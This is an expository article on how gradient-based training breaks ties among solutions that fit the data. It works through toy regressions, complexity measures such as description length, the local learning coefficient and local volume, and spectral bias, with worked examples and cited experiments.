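# Implicit regularization and simplicity biases of gradient-based training

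## Why training picks one solution when many fit the data

Implicit regularization, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, without an explicit penalty in the objective to cause this. It matters most for neural networks, because a modern network often has far more parameters than training examples. Such a network can fit its examples in many ways that give different predictions on new inputs, yet the solutions that training reaches often do well on unseen data.

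### Training, loss and ties

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the right answer (its label), such as a photograph with the name of the object in it. A neural network is a function that turns an input into a prediction through layers of simple operations. Its architecture fixes the operations and their arrangement, and therefore the set of functions the network can compute. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine which function in that set it computes. The loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels across the training set, and training means changing the weights to lower it.

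The basic method is gradient descent. From some initial setting of the weights, the procedure computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and moves every weight a little way against its slope:

w ← w − η · gradient of the loss at w

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes much less computation on a large dataset. Many practical versions add momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse.

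A network is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data. A setting of the parameters that fits every training example is an interpolating solution, and an overparameterized network usually has infinitely many. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a method that minimizes training error still requires two choices: which class of functions to consider, and how to break ties among equally good members. Classical statistical theory could ignore the second choice because its guarantees cover every function in the class at once. For large networks those guarantees are too weak to be informative, so more of the explanation for why the networks predict well on new data has to come from how ties are broken.

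### One equation, two unknowns

The smallest example with a tie has two weights and one training example. Let the model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the example have input (1, 2) and label 5. The model fits its data whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5,

and the solutions form a line in the plane. On the new input (1, 0) the prediction is simply w₁, which can be any number at all on that line. The data therefore leave the answer there completely open.

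The squared loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² has gradient (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2), which is the current error, a single number, times the training input. Every update is therefore a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and the error halves each time. The weights stay on the ray from (0, 0) through (1, 2), which crosses the line of solutions at (1, 2).

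This is also the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + t · (2, −1), because moving along (2, −1) leaves the prediction on the training example unchanged. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, so the squared length is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0.

The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. The point (4, −2) predicts 0 on the training example, as (0, 0) does, so the initial error is the same. Gradient descent again adds (1, 2) and stops at (5, 0). This is the solution nearest to the start, because the path meets the line of solutions at a right angle. But on the input (1, 0), the model that started at (0, 0) predicts 1, while the one that started at (4, −2) predicts 5. The starting point (4, −2) lies entirely along (2, −1), a direction in which the loss is flat. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights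 in a flat direction, so all of the starting point remains in the final solution.

The argument carries over to linear regression with any number of weights and examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay within the space those inputs span. Exactly one interpolating solution lies in that space, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves by the same right-angle argument that it has the least Euclidean norm (the length of the weight vector). The proof assumes that training reaches a perfect fit. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution closest to its starting point whatever the step size or batch size, as long as it converges to a fit. When training starts at zero, adding momentum doesn't change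 the solution either.

Solutions can also be ranked by measures other than Euclidean length. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input. Zhao's analysis implies that gradient descent approaches it if each weight is written as the square of another parameter and training starts very near zero. The solution with the smallest maximum entry is (5/3, 5/3), which sign-based descent reaches from zero. This method uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount, so the two weights rise together until 3w = 5. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove this convergence for regression on a single example in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, provided the steps shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit.

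| Solution | A way to reach it | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length | Largest entry | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | Gradient descent from (4, −2) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5) | Gradient descent on squared parameters, tiny start | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (5/3, 5/3) | Sign-based descent from (0, 0) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

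The popular optimizer Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, behaves similarly to sign-based descent here. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues showed in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) that Adam and two relatives, started from zero, converge to a solution whose entries are all the same size whenever such a solution exists with the right pattern of signs.

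Not every optimizer minimizes a norm of its own. Gunasekar and colleagues studied steepest descent, which takes the most downhill step of a given length, with length measured by norms other than the Euclidean one. On a problem with two equations and three unknowns, the endpoint depended on the step size, and even in the limit of infinitely small steps it was not the solution with the smallest norm of the chosen kind.

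### Explicit and implicit regularization

Statisticians had long broken such ties on purpose. Explicit regularization adds a penalty to the loss, most often a multiple of the squared length of the weights. In the example the objective becomes

½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²),

and its minimum sits at 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). With λ = 1 that is about (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17 on the training example where the label is 5. The penalty buys shorter weights at the price of a worse fit. As λ shrinks to zero the minimum moves to (1, 2), exactly where unpenalized gradient descent from zero ends up. Zhao proves this agreement for linear regression in general, and cautions that other parametrizations correspond to other penalties.

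Researchers differ on which regularizers count as explicit and which as implicit. Some treat dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units during training, as explicit, while *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as implicit. Dropout counts as implicit if only penalties written into the loss count as explicit.

Inductive bias is a wider term for anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system by its architecture, its data, its task, and a learning rule that includes the initialization. The data and the task determine what counts as a fit, so the choice among solutions that fit depends on the architecture, the initialization and the optimizer. In the toy problem, squaring the parameters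 changes the architecture, moving the start to (4, −2) changes the initialization, and using sign-based steps changes the optimizer. The three are much harder to separate in real networks, because changing the architecture also changes the effect of a given start or step.

### How the question arose

According to the textbook account, test performance should first improve as a network grows, because a larger network can represent the right function more closely, and then worsen, because it can also fit chance patterns in the training sample. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) tested this by training networks with a single hidden layer and varying the number of hidden units. The training sets were 50,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 40,000 from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with each image reduced to 100 pixels. Training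 used SGD with momentum, without explicit regularization, and ran to convergence.

On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, which is about 3,500 weights with 100 inputs and ten outputs. Test error kept falling in wider networks, and it did not rise even after the weights outnumbered the training examples, at roughly 455 units.

Test error might have fallen with width because wider networks could represent the true labelling more accurately. To exclude this explanation, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a very small network (four hidden units for MNIST, sixteen for CIFAR-10) and relabelled all the images with its predictions. A network of that size could represent the new labels exactly, but test error still fell with width when they trained on 2,000 relabelled images. They then changed 5 percent of the labels at random, which gave the larger networks noise to fit, and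 still found no significant overfitting. An optimizer that used the whole training set at every step gave almost identical results, which suggests that the randomness of SGD was not the cause.

They proposed that optimization steers towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm, and that a wider network may contain solutions of lower complexity than a narrow one. They admitted that they did not know which measure of complexity was relevant. They also claimed, without measuring it, that the vast majority of interpolating solutions in a large network would overfit badly.

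In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took networks that performed well on CIFAR-10, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained again with the same settings. The random labels had no relation to the images, so the networks could fit them only by memorizing. They memorized almost all of them, and training took only modestly longer. The table gives the results without explicit regularization. "Inception" and "Alexnet" are scaled-down versions of well-known convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and the other two are plain fully connected networks.

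| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

Networks trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of random labels without being tuned for the task. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

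A network's size and the set of functions it can represent are the same whether it is trained on true labels or random ones, so they can't by themselves explain good test performance. The Inception network's test error was about 14 percent with true labels and 90 percent with random ones. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs using only 2n + d weights.

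Explicit regularization does not fully explain why the networks generalized. Without random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), Inception's CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. On ImageNet, removing all explicit regularization lowered accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. However, the experiments do not show that the optimizer is the source of the remaining bias. The network with three hidden layers had more weights than Inception and also fitted the true labels perfectly, yet its test accuracy was 33 points lower, which suggests that architecture is a source of the bias.

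The norm of a solution is the obvious candidate for a complexity measure, but a lower norm did not go with better predictions in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They fitted MNIST exactly with the minimum-norm solution of a linear model on derived features, and got a test error of 1.2 percent without any penalty. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images beforehand, the error fell to 0.6 percent, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

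The toy equation suggests that comparing solutions by their norms means little unless the inputs are coded the same way. Suppose someone records the second input in units twice as large, so that the training input becomes (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero now ends with the weights at (2.5, 2.5), which is (2.5, 1.25) in the old units, and the prediction at (1, 0) moves from 1 to 2.5.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection. Classical theory had theorems connecting the simplicity of a class of functions to good generalization. In newer accounts, "simple" describes an individual solution with a low norm or short description, and they argue that this label takes the place of a theorem. The objection doesn't affect derivations like the one for (1, 2), which show only which solution training reaches. Whether that solution predicts well also depends on the data and needs a separate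 argument.

Neyshabur and colleagues hoped to find a single hidden measure of complexity, probably a norm, that would explain the success of large networks. Later work has found many distinct biases, which depend on the loss, parametrization, starting point and optimizer. Rudoler and colleagues observe that rigorous analysis is still mostly limited to simple settings.

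## What "simple" can mean and how it is measured

Whether training prefers simple solutions depends on what counts as simple. A norm measures a particular setting of the weights, while other measures describe the function those weights compute or the region of weight space around them. These measures can rank the same functions differently. They are easiest to compare on functions of bits, because a finite list of outputs describes such a function completely.

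### Short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for every object. A Boolean function of n bits has a truth table with 2ⁿ entries, one output bit for each input. For seven bits, the table has 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Most of them have no description much shorter than the table, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs are shorter than 118 bits, so these programs cover less than one function in a thousand.

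Parity, the function that outputs whether an odd number of the bits are 1, is one of the exceptions. A program can compute it for any number of bits by adding them up and checking whether the total is odd.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experiments substitute a compression method. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used Lempel-Ziv complexity. The method reads the truth table as one string and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. With the inputs in numerical order from 000 to 111, parity on three bits gives 01101001, which splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and a leftover 1. For a string of N entries that splits into W words read forwards and W′ read backwards, the complexity is

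log₂N · (W + W′)/2,

except that a constant string scores log₂N. The calculation is quick once the table exists, but the table doubles with every extra bit.

When the table for parity doubles, the new half consists of two blocks that already occur in the old half, so it adds only about two words. Parity on many bits therefore has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but only if the inputs are listed in a convenient order. In a scrambled order, the same function gives a string with no visible pattern. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and consider it negligible for simple orders such as the numerical one. The method also fails to detect regularities other than repetition. For example, the digits of π have high Lempel-Ziv complexity even though a short program can print them.

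Another of their measures was the size of the smallest formula made of AND groups joined by ORs. Parity on seven bits needs 64 groups, one for each input with an odd number of 1s, and no seven-bit function needs more. So parity has a short description only in a language that can count or add.

### Degree and sensitivity

The sensitivity of a Boolean function at an n-bit input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that parity has the largest possible average sensitivity, n, because every flip changes the output.

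To define degree, write each bit as z = +1 for 0 and z = −1 for 1, and code the output the same way. Every function then has exactly one expansion

f = Σ c_S · (product of the bits in S),

where S runs over all sets of bits. The degree is the size of the largest set whose coefficient c_S is not zero. The squared coefficients are the Fourier weights, and they determine the average sensitivity:

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · c_S²

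This is because flipping bit i changes the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the others the same, so f changes by twice the sum of the terms containing bit i. Since f is always +1 or −1, the square of that sum is 1 where the flip changes the output and 0 elsewhere. The product of two different terms averages to zero over all inputs, so the average of the square is the sum of c_S² over the sets that contain bit i. Adding this up over all the bits gives the average sensitivity and counts each c_S² |S| times. The Fourier weights c_S² sum to 1, so average sensitivity is a weighted average of the sizes of the terms and can't exceed the degree.

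| Function of three bits | Outputs for 000 to 111 | Expansion | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 00000000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 00001111 | z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 00010111 | ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − ½z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Parity | 01101001 | z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 3 |

For majority, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, while two of the three flips change it at each of the other six inputs, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The identity also gives 1.5, with 3 · ¼ from the single bits and 3 · ¼ from the product of all three.

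Majority and parity have the same degree but very different sensitivity. A function that is almost constant can also have high degree. The AND of 20 bits has degree 20, but it differs from a constant on only one of about a million inputs, and its average sensitivity is about 0.00004.

Calculating either quantity exactly requires the output on all 2ⁿ inputs. Sampling gives a good estimate of average sensitivity, and Bhattamishra and colleagues used 10,000 random strings for inputs longer than ten bits. Sampling can't establish the degree, because a tiny coefficient on the largest product is enough to raise it. Average sensitivity as defined here weights all inputs equally. Both measures also depend on how the input is coded. For example, if one input bit already records the parity of the others, that parity has degree 1. For real-valued inputs, frequency plays a similar role, but a full Fourier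 transform over images is intractable, so *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) used proxies.

Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity. Parity is one such function, so it is a test for any claim that networks prefer simple functions. Networks should find parity easy for any number of bits if they prefer short programs, but parity on many bits should be among the hardest functions for them to find if they prefer low degree or low sensitivity.

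### Description length by prediction

We rarely have a short program for a trained network, but we can estimate its description length from how quickly it learned. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagine that Alice has a set of labeled images and Bob has the same images without labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a model that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 at p = 0.9. Without a model, sending the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 takes 166,000 bits. Alice could send a trained network first, but a million weights at 32 bits each would take about 200 times as many bits as sending the labels without a model.

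Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. Alice sends the first few labels at full price, and both of them train the same network on these, with the same random seed, so that their copies match. She uses the network to encode the next block of labels, both retrain on everything Bob has received, and the process repeats. If pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before example i, the total cost is

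Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Sending the labels this way took 45,300 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4,100 for MNIST, compared with 199,000 for MNIST without a model. Random labels can almost never be compressed, by the same counting argument that applies to truth tables. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to memorize random labels would therefore not have reduced the number of bits needed to send them.

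The total code length covers both the labels and the network. Blier and Ollivier subtract the code length of the same labels under the final network, and interpret the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data. On a plot of code length per label against the number of examples seen, this difference is the area between the curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model as one "that is learned *quickly*", meaning from few examples. Interpreting the difference as information in the weights was only a heuristic until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the expected difference is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces.

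This description length includes memorized labels. Suppose a network predicts each new yes-or-no label at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends up memorizing all N of them. Its final loss on those labels is close to zero, so subtracting it from the total of N bits gives a description length of about N bits.

Prequential length depends on the whole learner, including its architecture, optimizer and initialization. Pretraining can shorten it by reducing the number of examples the network needs. Parity has a short program, but its prequential description is long for any network that needs many examples to learn it. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains that one has to add the length of a program for the learner to turn prequential length into an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data.

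The main drawback is having to retrain from scratch. Marty and colleagues do this less often, only at dataset sizes that grow exponentially. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a cruder estimate that uses the loss curve of an existing training run instead. Large networks can also predict badly when they have seen few examples, which inflates the total code length. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded new CIFAR-10 labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total code length did not fall below the uniform code's until 5,000.

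### The local learning coefficient

A different approach asks how precisely one has to specify the weights to keep the loss low. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a local minimum of the loss over the data distribution, and consider the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

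where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m = 1, each halving of ε costs λ more bits of precision, so a lower λ means a simpler solution.

For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below a tolerance ε is a disc of area πε, and λ = 1. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ = ¼. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first area shrinks 10,000-fold and the second only about tenfold. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has a line of solutions, and the low-loss region around it is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ everywhere on the line. The coefficient is therefore the same for the weights (1, 2) and (5, 0), although they give different predictions for the input (1, 0).

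Lau and colleagues prove that λ, unlike a norm, is unchanged by a smooth, invertible change of variables. λ does depend on the data distribution, which determines the loss. They estimate λ by taking noisy gradient steps from the trained weights, with a pull back towards those weights, and measuring the average rise in the loss. The estimate is this average multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. It matched the known values in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, with up to 100 million weights.

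Exact values are known for few other models, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the estimates on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the number of grid values a model needed grew linearly with its estimated λ, and linear fits explained at least 98 percent of the variance. But both quantities rise during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the close fit suggests.

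The estimates were also only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. The results are sensitive to the sampler's settings, so the team compares values only within one model's training run. A single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre GPU.

### Local volume

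Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the size of the region instead of how fast it shrinks. Their local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution land in a neighbourhood of the trained network where behaviour is nearly the same as the trained network's. They mostly measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra code length needed to encode one network's outputs using the other's probabilities. The usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. The negative logarithm of the volume is a description length, so a smaller neighbourhood means a more complex network.

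The estimator starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and uses binary search to find the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. It repeats this for many directions. In n dimensions, ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, and a similar formula applies to the Gaussian distribution used for initialization. The method counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the cutoff.

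With so many dimensions, the average depends almost entirely on rare long directions. In a million dimensions, a direction 1 percent longer than another contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the longest directions, so the estimate comes out far too small. The chance of overestimating by a factor of at least 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so Scherlis and Belrose treat the result as a lower bound. They raise this bound by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify flat directions from Adam's running average of squared gradients.

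For a trained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits that ordinary storage uses. The estimate of the volume may be far too low, or the measure may heavily penalize weights that have grown far beyond their typical initial size. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, so comparisons between networks are more informative than any single figure.

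During Pythia's training, the volume of the network's neighbourhood dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly, roughly exponentially, as one would expect if the network's description grows as it learns. Another experiment compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. One was "poisoned" with a loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized worse. The poisoned network ended with the smaller neighbourhood, even when behaviour was measured only on clean training images.

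For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood became smaller than the other network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison images also diverged strongly from each other. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first held back learning and only later caused overfitting. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so volume is informative about generalization only when comparing networks that fit the training data equally well. With that restriction, the result fits the volume hypothesis, though it comes from one architecture and an artificial kind of overfitting.

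Estimating local volume requires no labels and far fewer samples than estimating the local learning coefficient λ, but the result depends on the cutoff, the inputs used for comparison, the parametrization and the initialization distribution. The two measures also imply different shapes for the region. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia, the volume scaled with an exponent of about half the number of weights, as it would in an ordinary bowl. This exponent is about 15 million for the 31-million-parameter model, whereas the estimates of λ for the Pythia models were in the hundreds. They think the gap may come from using the divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian distribution, which limits how much flat directions can contribute.

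## Low frequencies first, and what early stopping does

A function on an interval can be written as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, where a wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the interval. A gentle trend consists mostly of low frequencies, while rapid wiggles need high ones. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit the low frequencies of a target function first and the high frequencies much later. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias, or the frequency principle. For very wide networks, it follows from a short calculation.

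### How each part of the error shrinks

Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors over the training examples. A gradient step changes the weights, and this changes the prediction on every example. If the step is small, the prediction on example i changes by

−η · Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the current error on example j. K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one of the prediction at xᵢ and one of the prediction at xⱼ. It is large when the same weights affect both predictions in the same way, so that correcting one also moves the other. This is the neural tangent kernel, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. This is the kernel regime.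 In the rich regime, the kernel changes along with the network's internal features.

If K is constant, each step multiplies the list of errors by the matrix I − ηK. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the training set that K only rescales, each by its own eigenvalue λ. Gradient descent therefore shrinks each pattern separately, and after t steps the fraction of it that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^t.

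With η = 0.5, 20 steps reduce an error component with λ = 1 to about a millionth of its initial size. A component with λ = 0.01 keeps about 90 percent of its initial size after 20 steps and takes 139 steps to halve. In the earlier example with the single equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the kernel is the number 1² + 2² = 5. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.5, so the error halved at every step.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) connects eigenvalues with frequencies by placing the training inputs evenly around a circle. It studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the eigenvectors of any such kernel are sines and cosines. The eigenvalue for frequency k is close to 1/(π²k²),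 so the time needed to fit a wave of that frequency grows as k². For inputs on higher-dimensional spheres, the paper's numerical estimates suggest that the time grows roughly as k^d, where d is the dimension of the sphere's surface.

Learning speed depends on the eigenvalue rather than directly on the frequency. If the hidden units have no bias terms (adjustable constants added to their inputs), the eigenvalue is zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Such a network can't represent a wave of frequency 3, although it can learn one of frequency 4.

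If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training error eventually disappears at every frequency, so the order of learning alone would not affect a network trained to convergence. But a network in the kernel regime is linear in its weights, so, as in linear regression, gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution closest to the starting weights. Producing a component of a given size takes a squared weight change proportional to 1/λ, which is larger for high frequencies, so the final function contains few of them beyond what the data require. Basri and colleagues saw something similar in a deep network, which filled a gap in its training data with a slow wave rather than a more direct curve, which would have contained some high frequencies.

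### Sine waves and photographs

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted them from lowest frequency to highest. The order stayed the same when the amplitudes increased with frequency, from 0.1 to 1. The highest-frequency wave then contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the lowest, so fitting the largest error first can't explain the order.

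Rahaman and colleagues also moved the weights of a trained network in random directions. This damaged the high-frequency components much more than the low ones, and they concluded that weights expressing high frequencies occupy a small volume of weight space. On this view, frequency is related to both learning speed and the volume measures described earlier.

Basri and colleagues tested the predicted rates by training networks on one frequency at a time until the error fell to 5 percent of its initial value.

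| Network | Inputs | Predicted training time | Measured training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 4,000 units | Circle | k² | k^1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | Circle | k² | k^1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | Circle | k² | k^2.11 |
| One hidden layer, 16,000 units | Sphere | k³ | k^2.87 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | Sphere | k³ | k^3.13 |

The agreement is better than the theory guarantees. The theorem behind the prediction requires a width that grows at least as the seventh power of the number of examples. For the 1,001 points on the circle, that is around 10²¹ units per layer before counting other factors, while the deep networks had 256. However, the inputs were evenly spaced and each target was a single wave. When the target combined frequencies 4 and 14, a network fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training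 data) but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole function. That is about 440 times as many, whereas k² implies about 12 times.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured the bias on photographs by adding a wave to the labels of CIFAR-10. They took some of the probability in each label from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten classes. The amount they moved oscillated with the length of the image vector. Then they checked whether the network's predictions on validation images followed the oscillation. Networks fitted slow oscillations almost immediately and did not fit the fastest ones at all within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

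Their other method gradually blends one validation image into another and measures how much of the variation in the network's output lies above a fixed frequency. On CIFAR-10, this share rose during training for pairs of images from different classes but fell for pairs from the same class. Among the six architectures they compared, the more accurate ones had higher frequencies between classes and lower ones within a class. More training data, better augmentation and distillation (training a new copy of a network on the old one's outputs) also raised accuracy and widened this difference. Overall, interventions that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies.

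A good classifier has to change its answer sharply at the boundary between classes but can be smooth elsewhere, so a lower overall frequency does not indicate a better classifier. The fall within classes is also unexpected if networks simply add ever higher frequencies everywhere. On ImageNet, which has more varied classes, the frequency within a class fell during training for some architectures and rose for others, though more slowly than between classes. ResNet50, a standard image network, had higher frequencies within the more diverse classes. A weakness of the method is that it partly measures behaviour on unnatural inputs, because a blend of two photographs is not a realistic photograph.

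### Activation functions and data density

The shape of the hidden units affects the eigenvalues. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) analyses networks with n hidden units at evenly spaced positions on an interval, where training adjusts only the output weights. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴ with ReLU units but stays bounded with "Hat" units, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A ReLU unit changes the function everywhere to the right of its position, so a narrow wiggle requires many units to cancel one another, whereas a narrow Hat unit changes only a small stretch of the function.

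Hong and colleagues then trained all the weights of networks with 8,000 hidden units on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. Networks with ReLU or tanh units showed spectral bias, and the Hat network did not. But the Hat network's initial weights were eight times as large, which may explain part of the difference. The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) shows that frequency k contributes to the gradient of a tanh unit with input weight w in proportion to roughly exp(−πk/2|w|). For k = 10, this factor is about 10⁻⁷ when w = 1 and about 0.2 when w = 10. The strength of the bias therefore depends on the scale of the weights as well as the activation function.

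Networks also learn faster where training inputs are denser, according to a 2020 follow-up by Basri and others that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe. Partway through training, the learned function therefore contains higher frequencies in dense regions than in sparse ones. This may explain why the CIFAR-10 networks fitted oscillating labels more easily along directions of image space in which natural photographs vary a lot, though Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not rule out the convolutional architecture as the cause.

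### Costs and cures in differential equations

Spectral bias causes trouble in physics and engineering, where the solutions of differential equations often combine slow and fast variation. A physics-informed neural network outputs a candidate solution, and its loss measures how badly this solution violates the equation at sampled points. Classical iterative solvers, by contrast, remove high-frequency errors first. Multigrid methods combine them with corrections on coarser grids to reduce errors at all frequencies at a similar rate. Xu and colleagues conclude that neural solvers are still less efficient and reliable than such methods, and must overcome spectral bias to match them.

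Derivatives in the loss partly counteract the bias toward low frequencies, because differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) analyzes this effect in a test problem whose solution contains frequencies 1, 6 and 36. A loss based on squared second derivatives weights each squared error by k⁴, so an error at frequency 36 counts about 1.7 million times as much as an equal error at frequency 1. Xu and colleagues note that networks generally still fit low frequencies first, and that higher derivatives can make training unstable.

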